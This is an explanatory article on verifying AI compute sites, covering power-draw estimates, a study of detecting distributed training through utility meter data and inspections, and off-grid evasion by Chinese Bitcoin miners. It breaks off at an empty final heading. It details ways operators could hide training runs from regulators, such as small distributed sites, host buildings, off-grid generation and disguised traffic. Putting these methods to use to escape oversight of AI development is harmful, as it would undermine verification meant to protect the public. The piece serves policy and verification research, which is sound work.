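# Can compute facilities be verified independently of grid power monitoring?

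## How electricity use reveals computing, and what private power takes away

Compute verification means checking where large collections of AI chips are and what their operators run on them. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors working together for months. These processors sit in data centres, buildings that supply them with power, cooling and network links. Most proposals for international rules on advanced AI therefore start from the hardware, which is easier to count than software. The hardware also uses a lot of electricity, which utilities already measure to bill for it. Several researchers have proposed using those measurements to find unreported computing sites, but a site with its own power plant may never appear in the utility's measurements.

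### Why anyone would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies and governments that hold back for safety reasons risk falling behind rivals that don't, so each has little reason to accept a limit unless it can see that the others are keeping it. Within a single country, a careless or malicious company may also ignore a rule that nobody enforces.

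*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to break such a rule, which are to have an unauthorised data centre or to carry out an unauthorised training run, possibly at a site that inspectors already know about. A site is declared if an operator or state has reported it under an agreement, and undeclared if not. Completeness means that all the relevant chips are accounted for, and correctness means that operators use the declared chips as they stated.

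The terms "correctness" and "completeness" come from nuclear inspection. According to a US Department of Energy timeline, the International Atomic Energy Agency discovered a covert weapons programme in Iraq in 1991, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should verify completeness as well as correctness. An inspector can accurately count every item in a declared store and still miss an undeclared one.

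Private power mostly makes it harder to check that every site has been declared. At a declared site, inspectors can put their own instruments on the cables, so it matters little who generates the power. One way to find undeclared sites is to track the chips, using a registry that records each chip's owner and location from manufacture onward. But a registry begins with new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the chips already in circulation when an agreement starts still have to be located, and electricity use is one of the few traces they leave.

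### From one chip to the meter

People usually measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, so sites that use different hardware can be compared. Parshall (2026) calculates how much electricity one H100 adds to a customer's metered use in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*.

Nvidia rates the chip itself at 700 watts, but it can't run alone. A standard server holds eight chips along with ordinary processors, memory, fans and power converters, and Nvidia rates the whole server at 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or about 1.28 kW per chip. Real servers draw less. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier and a language model on one such server and recorded a peak of about 8.4 kW, even with the chips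 close to fully busy. That is 1.05 kW per chip, which Parshall rounds to 1 kW. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and removing the heat adds between 30% and 110% to the electricity used. Parshall uses 60%, which gives about 1.6 kW per chip at the meter.

| H100 chips | Servers in use | At the meter, 60% overhead | At the meter, 20% overhead | US households using as much (at 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
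| 16 | 16 kW | 26 kW | 19 kW | about 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 16 MW | 12 MW | about 13,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 160 MW | 120 MW | about 130,000 |

The smallest size in the table is the largest cluster that could go unregistered under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that favours strict limits on AI. The largest size in the table is at the lower end of what the industry builds for training, which *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) puts at hundreds of megawatts (MW) to 10,000 MW.

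The cooling overhead is the least certain figure here. Engineers express it as power usage effectiveness, the electricity entering a facility divided by the electricity reaching its computers, so Parshall's 60% corresponds to a ratio of 1.6. That looks high for a large purpose-built site. *Powering the Future of AI* (2026) uses International Energy Agency projections of 1.45 for 2024 and 1.29 for 2030, and *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026) assumes 1.2. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents covers only the computers, not cooling.

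Estimating the number of chips from megawatts is harder still. An air-cooled server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips does the work of about 18 H100s and, by Parshall's estimate, adds about 18 kW at the meter, so each H100-equivalent now adds roughly 1 kW, down from 1.6 kW. The figure also changes if chips are older or less busy. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) estimates that 155,410 processors belonging to the Chinese company Alibaba draw 55.8 MW including cooling, or about 0.36 kW each, for a mixed fleet with low reported utilisation. A load of 16 MW could therefore mean 10,000 busy H100s, or several times as many weaker chips.

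### Steady demand, day and night

The timing of electricity demand helps distinguish a computing site from the many factories and hospitals that use as much. Load factor, which is average electricity use divided by peak use, is close to 1 for a load that runs steadily day and night. Parshall puts the typical business at about 0.5, because it opens in the morning and closes in the evening. AI chips are too expensive to switch off at night. An operator who ran them half the time to look like an office would get half the computing or have to buy twice as many chips.

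Li's study of the Alibaba fleet is the best evidence on how steady such a load is in practice. Over 185 days the fleet had a load factor of 0.82, and demand varied within a day by only about 6% of its average. Li estimated power from records of chip activity because the data included no meter readings. The 0.82 probably understates how steady the load was, because Alibaba was adding capacity throughout. Demand was 39% higher in the last week than in the first, which lowers the average relative to the peak. *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* uses profiles for a 100 MW facility with a load factor of about 0.95 when the work is nearly constant and 0.85 when it follows customers' daily habits.

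Not every data centre has such flat demand. *Powering the Future of AI* gives load factors above 0.67 for large data centres in Britain and above 0.52 for large ones in Texas, and a load factor of 0.52 is hard to distinguish from that of an ordinary business. Koopmanschap and Barten list cryptocurrency mines, cold stores, telephone exchanges and smelters among the customers with flat demand, so a flat profile is a reason to look at a site but not proof that it is a data centre.

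During training, power use changes within seconds because the chips regularly pause to exchange results or save their work, and power drops across all the servers at once. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows power switching abruptly between high and low in eight servers training a language model. Most commercial meters in the United States log consumption every 15 minutes or every hour, so their readings average out these drops.

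### Four ways to supply a site

Grid metering is the measurement of electricity by a utility, either at a customer's connection or further up the public network. Power travels from a generating plant along high-voltage lines, then through substations and local lines to customers' meters. The electricity entering a branch of the network must equal the electricity leaving it, apart from small losses. An energy balance compares the two totals, and a gap beyond those losses points to unrecorded use. How much of this monitoring a site avoids depends on how it gets its power.

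With ordinary grid supply, the customer's meter records the whole load, computers and cooling together. The utility knows the address, the size of the connection and the pattern of demand through the day, but not what the electricity is for.

Another site might keep its grid connection and run its own generator "behind the meter", meaning on the customer's side of it. The utility then measures only the difference between what the site uses and what it generates. Parshall's data include a small example from the California Institute of Technology campus, where one group of buildings draws about 1.7 MW, on-site generation supplies about 0.7 MW of that, and the meters at the transformer record the net flow. A data centre whose generators covered all its needs could show almost no grid use for months. The utility would still know that a customer was there, and in the United States so would the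 federal government, because the Energy Information Administration (EIA) requires an annual report on any power plant of 1 MW or more that can draw power from the grid or deliver power to it.

An off-grid site has no connection to the public network, and it is the only arrangement that removes the meter entirely. It also defeats the energy balance, because electricity that never enters the network leaves no gap between the network's recorded supply and use. The EIA's reporting rule covers only grid-connected generators, so even a gas plant big enough to run 10,000 H100s falls outside that federal inventory if it has no link to the grid.

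In the last arrangement, a computing site is hidden inside a host, a larger building or plant whose own electricity use masks it. The utility still meters the power but records one figure for both, so the reading doesn't reveal the computing. Parshall assumes that someone would notice if the hidden site took more than a fifth of the total, so 16 chips would need a host averaging about 130 kW, the scale of a fairly large commercial building. By the same rule, 100,000 chips would need a host drawing 800 MW. A host can also have its own generators, as many refineries and chemical works do. The utility's meter then misses the power generated on site, and the host's other electricity use still masks the computing load.

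Governments have recently begun to encourage private supply by asking large electricity users to build, bring or buy the new supply they need, a policy called "bring your own generation". A company can do this without leaving the grid by paying for a new power station that feeds the public network.

Official statistics don't yet make up for what the meters miss. In November 2026 the EIA proposed an annual survey of every US data centre with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, saying that no existing source measures their energy use comprehensively. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the notice does not state whether operators would have to answer, and that the agency would publish only aggregate results. The EIA's administrator had earlier told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the agency's pilot studies would include questions about generation behind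 the meter. Those questions could help with privately powered sites whose operators answer honestly, but an operator trying to hide a site is unlikely to respond.

### Who is hiding, and from whom

A private group inside a cooperating state is the easier evader to detect. The regulator can obtain utility records and send inspectors, though it may need legal powers to do so. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) notes that contracts between data centres and utilities are often confidential. The regulator can also trust the meters, because the utility has no stake in the deception. Parshall's findings therefore apply to this domestic case, and an evader who leaves the grid deprives the regulator of reliable evidence.

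A state hiding a site from other states can order its utilities to withhold or falsify records. Other governments then rely on national technical means, a state's own ways of watching another without its permission, chiefly satellites. Wasil and colleagues include energy monitoring in this category, using grid data obtained by espionage or devices that measure grid activity. They expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat the need for utility cooperation as a limit on power monitoring between adversaries. Moving a site off-grid takes much less information from a foreign verifier than from a domestic regulator, because the foreign verifier could never rely on utility records.

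Koopmanschap and Barten hold that power monitoring is relatively easy to defeat at any scale, because an operator can generate electricity off-grid and bring-your-own-generation policies may make that look normal. Parshall disagrees, holding that private generation only moves the evidence from the customer's meter, which no longer shows the load, to the power plant, whose exports, production and emissions must still be consistent with one another.

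They discuss slightly different sites. Parshall sets off-grid power aside, and makes the point about self-generation in a footnote on big industrial plants that sell surplus electricity through a metered connection and report their generation every month. A site without a grid connection has no metered exports, and the EIA's rule for grid-connected plants doesn't apply to it. But sixteen megawatts of electricity still has to come from fuel, sunlight or some other source, and nearly all of it still leaves the building as heat, so the argument depends on whether anyone outside can observe the energy source or the heat.

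## What grid monitoring can find: the 2026 Canary Institute study

A large data centre is hard to hide regardless of who supplies its power, so Parshall, of the Canary Institute, studied a case that is harder to detect, in which one training run is spread over a hundred or more small sites across the United States. All of the results depend on utility records, so they give a measure of what an operator gains by leaving the grid.

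### Splitting a training run into small sites

In ordinary training, chips exchange results at every step, so developers keep them in one building with very fast links. Distributed training relaxes that requirement. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own full copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites average their changes over the internet and repeat. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models runs over a connection of 100 megabits per second, which is slower than the average American home's download speed and thousands of times slower than the links inside a data centre.

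Rahman warns that a run split into pieces below a regulator's monitoring threshold "would be undetectable by thermal and electrical means". Parshall's results contradict the claim about electrical detection, at least for sites that buy power from a utility whose records the regulator can read.

The smallest site Parshall considers has 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in the draft treaty, and draws about 26 kW. The number of such sites a training run needs depends on its size, measured in arithmetic operations. One H100 working at 40% of its rated 8-bit speed performs about 5 × 10²² operations in two years, so a two-year run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 2,000 chips, or 124 sites. California's SB 53 regulates developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-5 took about two-thirds of that number.

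Splitting the run wastes some computing, which raises Parshall's central estimate to 131 sites. The draft treaty also limits the memory at each unregistered site. An evader who kept to that limit would have to train a smaller model for longer, and would need 298 sites.

The two-year deadline comes from Rahman, who adapted a formula for the longest training run worth starting. A run is too long if a later one, with better chips and methods, would overtake it. The limit is one divided by the sum of three yearly growth rates, for chip performance per dollar, algorithms and spending. Rahman assumes that a strict treaty would slow these to 6%, 50% and 3%, which gives a limit of about 740 days. At today's rates the limit is about four and a half months, and an evader would need over five times as many chips running at once to finish in that time.

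Nobody has trained a model this way at close to this scale. The largest published DiLoCo run that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used about 1/200 of 10²⁶ operations. Rahman estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations would need 4,706 sites, far more than Parshall's estimate. Parshall used the same simulator but assumed a connection ten times faster and a smaller penalty for averaging many copies of a model that have drifted apart. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because a less efficient method needs more sites, which gives inspectors more to find. Even a perfect method of splitting the work would need 124 sites with the same chips and deadline.

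### A site with its own meter

Parshall rules out private homes first. The transformer that serves a home typically carries 25 to 50 kW, so one site would take at least half its capacity. The house would probably also need a second air conditioner that runs all winter.

That leaves about 20 million commercial meters and 1 million industrial ones. About 85% of the commercial meters are smart meters, which take readings often enough to calculate average load and load factor.

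Filtering by average load rules out most candidates. Parshall estimates from a federal survey that 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings, or 16%, average more than 25 kW. Filtering by load factor rules out most of the rest. In a set of 796 measured buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If that 0.8% held nationwide, about 3,700 buildings of that size would look like a computing site running constantly, few enough for inspectors to visit them all.

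The true number could be lower or higher. A simulation of the national building stock contains almost no buildings that steady, but Parshall considers the simulated buildings too variable to trust on this point. The measured buildings mostly belong to universities and public bodies. Neither figure covers buildings between 25 and 50 kW, the range that would include a 16-chip site on its own meter. Inspectors would also need several months of readings, since 32 of the 796 buildings passed 0.9 in their steadiest month.

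The load-factor cut-off of 0.9 suits a site that trains continuously. The Alibaba fleet that Li studied had a load factor of 0.82 over half a year of growth, so this cut-off could miss a site whose work rises and falls with customer demand. Lowering it would catch more such sites but also flag more ordinary businesses.

### A site inside a host

An evader who knew about this screen would hide the chips at a site that already uses electricity for something else. Parshall assumes the chips can take up to a fifth of the site's electricity unnoticed. On that assumption, about 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide 16 chips, and inspectors have to visit them at random.

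They only need to find one site to expose the run, and Parshall's formula rests on this. Suppose the evader has *S* sites, each in a different host, among *N* possible hosts. Inspectors visit *k* hosts over two years and never go back to the same one, so the chance that they visit any particular host is *k/N*. Let *d* be the chance that a visit to the right host finds the chips. One site then escapes with probability 1 − *dk/N*, and all of them escape with probability of about (1 − *dk/N*)^*S*. If inspectors want a chance *g* of finding at least one, they set that expression equal to 1 − *g* and solve for *k*:

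*k* = *N* × [1 − (1 − *g*)^(1/*S*)] ÷ *d*

For the run of 10²⁶ operations, *N* is 235,000 and *S* is 131. With a goal of 95% and visits that always succeed, the bracket comes to 0.0226, so inspectors would have to visit just over 2% of the possible hosts. That is about 5,300 hosts over two years, or about 2,650 a year. For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) makes about 30,000 inspections a year.

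Parshall repeats the calculation for other runs, for larger sites and for visits that sometimes fail:

| Run (operations) | Chips per site | Hidden sites | Visits a year if all succeed | If three in four succeed | If half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 16 | 13 | 24,112 | 32,149 | 48,224 |
| 10²⁵ | 128 | 2 | 8,239 | 12,105 | 23,464 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,048 | 1 | 329 | 785 | 1,525 |
| 10²⁶ | 16 | 131 | 2,649 | 3,532 | 5,297 |
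| 10²⁶ | 128 | 18 | 1,627 | 2,169 | 3,254 |
| 10²⁶ | 2,048 | 1 | 329 | 785 | 1,525 |
| 10²⁷ | 16 | 1,313 | 267 | 356 | 534 |
| 10²⁷ | 128 | 174 | 181 | 242 | 362 |
| 10²⁷ | 2,048 | 12 | 77 | 102 | 153 |

Bigger runs are easier to catch. A run with ten times as much computing needs ten times as many sites, so inspectors need about a tenth as many visits to find one. Inspection is weakest against a run of 10²⁵ operations on 16-chip sites. Such a run would use 13 sites, and finding one of them among 235,000 hosts would occupy most of an agency the size of OSHA.

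Larger sites don't help the evader much either. A site with 2,048 chips draws 3.3 MW, and fewer than a thousand American businesses could hide it, so inspectors could visit nearly all of them. A run of 10²⁷ operations on a single site would take about 20,000 chips and 32 MW. About fifty industrial plants use enough electricity to hide that load, and some of the electricity they use comes from their own generators.

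Failed visits usually raise the number needed in proportion, so if half fail, inspectors need twice as many. The increase is steeper when a run uses only one or two sites, because inspectors who miss the right host have to go through the whole list again. Parshall treats each return visit as an independent chance to find the chips, which is probably too optimistic, since a site hidden well enough to fool one inspector will probably fool the next. Nobody has measured how often visits would succeed, so the last two columns are based on a guess.

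The table's figures also apply only if inspectors know the size of the sites they are looking for. If they don't, finding a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 6,748 visits a year instead of 2,649.

The 95% detection goal is also a choice. Parshall uses a rule from inspection theory that a rational evader goes ahead only if the chance of getting caught is less than the gain divided by the gain plus the penalty. A 50% chance is enough to deter an evader if the gain and the penalty are equal, but it takes 95% if the evader values the model nineteen times as much as they fear the penalty. Raising the goal to 99% would need only about 1.4 times as many visits, so a cautious regulator could aim for that.

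### What utilities have already found

The closest precedent comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were bypassing their meters to steal electricity from BC Hydro, the provincial utility. According to BC Hydro's fact sheet *Smart Metering program*, more than 60% of growing operations were stealing electricity. In the public *Letter from Greg Reimer* (2016), Reimer, a BC Hydro executive, puts the theft at 500 gigawatt-hours a year in 2006 and later at 850, which cost the utility 105 million Canadian dollars a year.

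Parshall estimates from studies of police seizure files that each of these growers ran 20 to 32 kW of lighting, about the same load as a 16-chip site. That would mean 3,000 to 4,800 thieves at the peak, or as few as 1,200 if fans and cooling used as much power as they do in an American model. BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year before it had smart meters.

BC Hydro then replaced almost all of its customers' meters with smart meters and built an energy balance for every feeder, the local line from a substation, which serves about 1,300 customers on average. Equipment along each feeder measured the power going in, and software compared it with the total on the customers' meters. Investigators went out to look for the cause of any gap. BC Hydro says the programme cut theft by more than 80%.

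The energy balance contributed little to this. BC Hydro told its regulator in its *Smart Metering & Infrastructure Program Quarterly Update Report No. 20* (2015) that theft had been falling since 2012, two years before it began connecting most of the feeder equipment to its theft-detection system. Theft had fallen so far that the company cut its planned number of measuring points from 30,000 to 9,000. It had 9,116 in place by December 2015, according to its *Smart Metering & Infrastructure Program Quarterly Update Report No. 23* (2016). Most of the early fall therefore came from the new customer meters and from the analysis of individual meters and transformers.

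The savings are also BC Hydro's own estimates. Adrian Dix, an opposition politician, accused the company of inventing its theft figures to justify the cost of the meters. Reimer wrote the letter in reply, and cited a University of the Fraser Valley study as confirmation of the scale of the theft.

An energy balance finds only electricity that nobody pays for. An AI operator who pays the bill adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison, and no gap appears. To find a paying customer, a utility has to look at the customer's own pattern of use, as several have done:

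- Sacramento's municipal utility gave police lists of homes with high consumption. By 2023 its threshold had reportedly fallen to 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kW, or about a seventh of what the smallest AI site draws.
- Chelan County's utility in Washington State, which watched for long spikes in use, had found 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines by March 2018.
- Malaysia's national utility found 5,133 thefts of all kinds through smart meters between 2021 and 2025.

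In Dagestan, in southern Russia, engineers cut the internet to two villages without warning. The load fell by 3.2 MW, which they attributed to about 900 mining machines.

Parshall points out that nearly all of these customers were stealing electricity or running a business on a household tariff, so the utility had its own reason to look for them. A utility has no such reason to look for a business that pays for every kilowatt-hour. A regulator would have to ask for the search, and the law might not allow it.

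In November 2025 a California court ended the Sacramento scheme. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represented the people who sued, reports that police had repeatedly asked the utility to search the records of all 650,000 customers, and that the utility had passed on more than 33,000 tips. The judge ruled that searching everyone's records without a suspected crime was not an investigation, and that the scheme broke a state privacy law. Many of the tips must have been weak. Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025) notes that the utility's own analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use.

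The ruling concerns residents' data, and Parshall notes that American law gives commercial customers less protection against searches. But a national screen of business meters would also search every business without prior suspicion, so it would probably need its own law.

### False alarms and thin data

Parshall's visit counts assume that meter data exposes every site in a host less than five times its size. Parshall tested this assumption with a very simple screen, which flags any meter whose monthly use rises by 20% or more and stays up for six months. The test added an artificial 16-chip load to records from 804 real meters. When the results were weighted to the national mix of businesses, the screen missed 17% to 26% of the hidden sites in hosts of that size. Returning the missed hosts to the pool for random visits roughly doubles the pool. If half the visits also fail, the number of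 visits needed for the run of 10²⁶ operations rises about fourfold, to around 10,000 a year.

The screen also flagged 17 of the 804 meters when Parshall had added nothing to them. About 1.22 million American accounts are large enough to supply a 16-chip site. If the screen flagged the same share of those, about 2%, inspectors would have to clear about 26,000 innocent businesses, nearly as many as OSHA visits in a year. The counts in the table include only random visits, so they leave out this work. Inspectors could probably clear many of the businesses by phone, since a new production line or a second shift is easy to document.

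These rates come from one pair of years at 14 locations, mostly campuses, and only six of the meters were industrial. Many of the best hosts for a hidden site are factories, so the data are weakest where the screen would matter most. Parshall expects better methods to outperform this one but hasn't yet measured any of them as a national screen.

One possible method is to look for the regular swings in power use that training produces. Parshall took power logs from real training jobs on H100s and added them to recordings from the electrical networks of two California research campuses. One 16-chip job's power draw rose and fell by about 2.4 kW roughly every ten seconds. The detector found this pattern almost every hour, even on the main supply to a campus, when the whole job drew from one of the power line's three wires. Ordinary loads mostly masked the pattern when the job drew evenly from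 all three.

A detector like this raises far too many false alarms for national use. Parshall set it to allow about one a day on each feeder, which comes to 6 million a month across the country's 200,000 feeders. Reducing that to one a month would require a false alarm rate about six million times lower. Checking 2,500 alarms a month would take all of OSHA's capacity, and even then the rate would have to be 2,400 times lower. The recordings cover about three months at one campus and less than two weeks at the other, which is too little to show whether such rates are achievable. The building counts don't depend on this detector, because average load and load factor require only hourly readings.

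More efficient chips will also shrink the margin. With Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 processors, a site of 16 H100-equivalents would draw about 15 kW instead of 26 kW, and many more businesses could hide it. Parshall still expects the broad result to hold.

### Sites missing from the utility's list

All of these results depend on records the regulator can trust, and Parshall limits the conclusion to domestic regulation. A government hiding its own site could remove the host from the list before inspectors drew their sample, so random visits would never reach it.

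An off-grid site is missing from the list because it has no utility account. If the operator of the 131-site run took 118 sites off the grid, inspectors working from utility accounts could find only the other 13. By the formula's rough estimate, they would need about 24,000 visits a year instead of 2,650. If all 131 sites left the grid, sampling utility customers would never find any of them.

Without electricity records, inspectors could still pick buildings at random, but they would not know which ones use enough power to matter and would have to draw from all 5.9 million commercial buildings. If the hidden sites were in commercial buildings, a 95% chance of finding one would take about 67,000 visits a year. That is 25 times as many as with utility data and more than twice as many as OSHA conducts.

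An off-grid site also has to generate its own 26 kW, and its generator might reveal the site. Parshall doesn't estimate how often that would happen and leaves off-grid generation to future work.

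## Bitcoin miners who left the grid after China's 2021 ban

China's ban on Bitcoin mining led to the clearest real case of people running computers off the grid while a government searched electricity records for them. Miners use specialised machines to guess answers to mathematical puzzles, and whoever finds an answer first earns new bitcoins. The machines run day and night, as AI chips do. Electricity is the main running cost, so miners go where it is cheap.

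### The ban and the fall in mining

The usual measure of mining is hashrate, the number of guesses that machines make per second. Rauchs reported in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (2021) that China's share of the world total fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. George, Han and Salvo find in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (2026) that nearly 90% of Chinese mining took place in Xinjiang, Sichuan, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia, four provinces with plentiful energy.

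The government announced the ban in May 2021. In June, Sichuan ordered state-owned power companies to cut off 26 mining farms and to inspect mines that used privately supplied energy, according to The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining*. China's recorded hashrate fell to zero in July and August.

On 24 September the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, and ten other authorities published a notice extending the campaign nationwide. Bloomberg's *Hundreds of banned crypto miners were using electricity at China’s state firms* (2021) reports that the commission asked local officials to investigate abnormal electricity use, call in loans and end tax breaks. The notice also barred power generators from supplying miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021).

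That same month, China's recorded share jumped from zero to 22.3%, second only to the United States. By January 2022 it had fallen slightly to 21.1%, but because mining was growing worldwide, this represented about 30% more computing than in September.

Electricity statistics suggest that many miners left China. George and colleagues compared the four mining provinces with the rest of China before and after the ban, and found that it cut monthly electricity use in each of the four by about 1,170 gigawatt-hours, or 5%. The combined drop was 0.59% of China's total use, equivalent to a steady load of about 6,400 MW. Exports of mining machines to the United States also rose. A government can see a change this large in its own grid data, but it can't locate the remaining miners from provincial totals. The totals may also overstate how many miners left, if they omit those who moved from the grid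 to an isolated power plant.

### Where the mining figures come from

The recorded shares come from a research group at the University of Cambridge. Most miners join a mining pool, which combines the work of many machines and divides the rewards. The group asks pools where their members connect to the internet. Rauchs reports that the four pools that took part had about 37% of the world's hashrate.

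The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) lists off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites among the main ways that Chinese miners escaped the authorities. Its only source for this is a December 2021 CNBC article based on interviews with miners, so the two are not independent evidence.

The pool figures can misplace miners who route their connections through another country. They show Germany with 3.06% of world mining and Ireland with 1.97%, although the Cambridge researchers know of no significant mining in either. The researchers also doubt that miners could have found or built enough hidden sites to bring China's share back in a single month. They think it more likely that many miners kept working through the summer behind foreign addresses and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones, in which case the recorded zero was wrong. They expect rerouting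 to be a moderate problem in normal times, because a distant connection adds delay, which costs miners money.

A pool also can't tell how its members get their electricity, so nobody has measured how much of the surviving mining was off-grid. Seasonal changes in mining offer a rough test, because small dams in south-west China produce most of their power between May and late autumn. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% at the start of the wet season to 61.1% at its peak, as miners moved their machines there from coal-powered Xinjiang.

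After the ban, miners could no longer move to the coal regions in winter. Kevin Zhang of Foundry, a digital currency company, told CNBC that China's share of Bitcoin mining would therefore drop to about 5% as the dams dried up. The recorded share for January was four times that. Unless the mining pool figures were badly wrong, much of the surviving mining in China didn't depend on small dams.

A count of internet addresses supports this. CNBC reports that the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 found an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day, mostly in the coastal provinces of Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong. The count is inconclusive because an address reveals little about the size of a mine. But off-grid hydropower was probably only one of several ways that miners kept mining, and scattered machines on the ordinary grid may have mattered more.

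### Small dams and scattered machines

CNBC's main source was a miner it calls Ben, who ran about 1,000 machines on grid power and another 5,000 on hydropower in Sichuan. The grid-powered machines were spread across the country at friends' industrial sites. The others were at two sites, of 12 MW and 8 MW, that took power directly from small local plants. At one of these sites, Ben had leased an entire plant with no connection to the grid.

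These were large loads. At the 1.6 kW per chip that Parshall uses, 12 MW would run about 7,500 H100s and their cooling. Ben said people in China now considered any single mine above 1 MW sizeable.

Medium-sized miners did worst, according to another of CNBC's sources, because their electricity use was easy to spot and they could neither sell their machines nor run them at full capacity. Miners who stayed on the grid split up their operations. An industry insider quoted in the South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* also describes miners avoiding using too much power in one place in case the electricity company noticed. Miners evidently believed that the company was watching and would notice large loads, which fits Parshall's findings for the United States.

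Miners had reasons to leave the grid besides avoiding detection. Ben found grid electricity very expensive and made much better margins on hydropower. Wealthier miners were already connecting directly to power plants before the ban. Yicai Global reported that in November 2017 a county grid company in Sichuan ordered the hydropower stations on its network to stop mining, and that miners suggested moving to stations without a grid connection. Some of the off-grid mining after 2021 would therefore probably have happened without the ban.

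### Searching for power plants and internet traffic

The authorities kept using the grid to look for miners. Hashrate Index's *Chinese Officials Make New Efforts to Shut Down Bitcoin Miners* reports that State Grid, the state-owned grid company, reminded its provincial branches to remove them. This could work only for miners who were still connected to the grid. To find the others, officials checked the plants that supplied their power and the internet connections their machines needed.

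By the end of September 2021, Yunnan's energy authority had identified 246 small and midsize hydropower stations and ordered them to stop supplying miners. The authority said this could save about 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Forkast's *China’s Yunnan province eradicates illegal power supply for Bitcoin mining*. That averages about 230 MW, or a little under 1 MW per station. The same electricity could run about 140,000 H100s, or nearly 600 per station.

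The national notice applied the same approach across the country. It prohibited generators, "especially small hydropower enterprises", from supplying miners through the grid or special lines, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021). A private line from a dam to a mine bypasses the utility's meter, but the dam can't be moved and its owner can be held responsible. Officials also have far fewer power plants to check than electricity customers. Even so, Sichuan has thousands of dams, and CNBC's sources considered them harder to identify and track than northern coal plants.

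The penalties for plant owners could be small. In May 2022, regulators fined a hydropower plant in Hubei province 43,493 yuan (about $6,500), twice the 21,747 yuan it had earned from miners, and confiscated those earnings, Forkast reports. By the inspection rule that Parshall uses, a plant owner facing that penalty would still expect to profit if the chance of getting caught was less than one in three.

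Jiangsu province began its search for miners with internet traffic. A mining machine has to stay in contact with its pool, so investigators could trace the connection to a location, find the electricity account there, and only then check the meter. Bloomberg reports that the province found about 4,500 addresses linked to mining, which together used 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 2.4 kW per address, less than a tenth of what the smallest AI site in Parshall's study would draw. All the addresses combined used only about 0.01% of the province's electricity, so Jiangsu could hardly have noticed them in its overall demand.

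Miners adapted to this as well. Ben told CNBC that some foreign pools helped their Chinese members disguise their traffic, so that a large mine looked like a handful of machines. The Jiangsu count may therefore have included mostly small or careless miners.

### Concealment or tolerance

Ben's own mine survived even after the authorities noticed it. China Telecom, a state-owned telecoms company, flagged suspicious activity, and the report passed through the central government to local officials, who telephoned the power plant. The plant's owner liked Ben and covered for him. Ben switched the machines off for a few days, disguised the traffic better and started again. CNBC describes the clue as suspicious electricity use, but a telecoms company is better placed to see network traffic, which is what Ben changed. Either way, the detection worked, but enforcement failed because officials relied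 on the word of a man who was earning money from the mine.

Many miners also operated in state buildings. About a fifth of the addresses linked to mining in Jiangsu belonged to public institutions. In Zhejiang, the Communist Party's anti-corruption body found mining that used the resources of dozens of state-owned entities, and nearly 50 people received penalties. Officials were enforcing the ban against their own colleagues in these cases, so official tolerance of mining was far from complete in 2021.

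Bitcoin mining in China appears to have grown since. In November 2025, Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* put China's share of world mining at 14% at the end of October, using an industry tracker's figures. CryptoQuant, a data company, estimated 15% to 20%. Equipment sales provide a check that doesn't depend on where miners appear to connect from. Canaan, a large manufacturer of mining machines, made 30.3% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022.

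The people Reuters interviewed said little about hiding. A miner in Xinjiang said the province had more electricity than it could send elsewhere and that new mining projects were under construction. A source at an equipment maker pointed to local governments that had built too many data centres and had spare computing capacity. The 2021 notice had specifically prohibited mining under the name of a data centre. Beijing has not lifted the ban, and neither the national planners nor the Xinjiang government answered Reuters' questions.

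The scale of the later recovery makes secrecy an unlikely explanation for it. George and colleagues cite estimates that Bitcoin mining uses as much electricity as the Netherlands, or roughly 110 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Fourteen per cent of that would be a steady load of more than 1,700 MW, as much as a hundred sites with 10,000 H100s each. Local officials could hardly overlook that much new demand in a few provinces, particularly if some of it was in data centres they had paid for. Concealment probably mattered most in the first year of the ban, when the state was actively searching, and local tolerance explains the recovery better.

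### How far the comparison with AI holds

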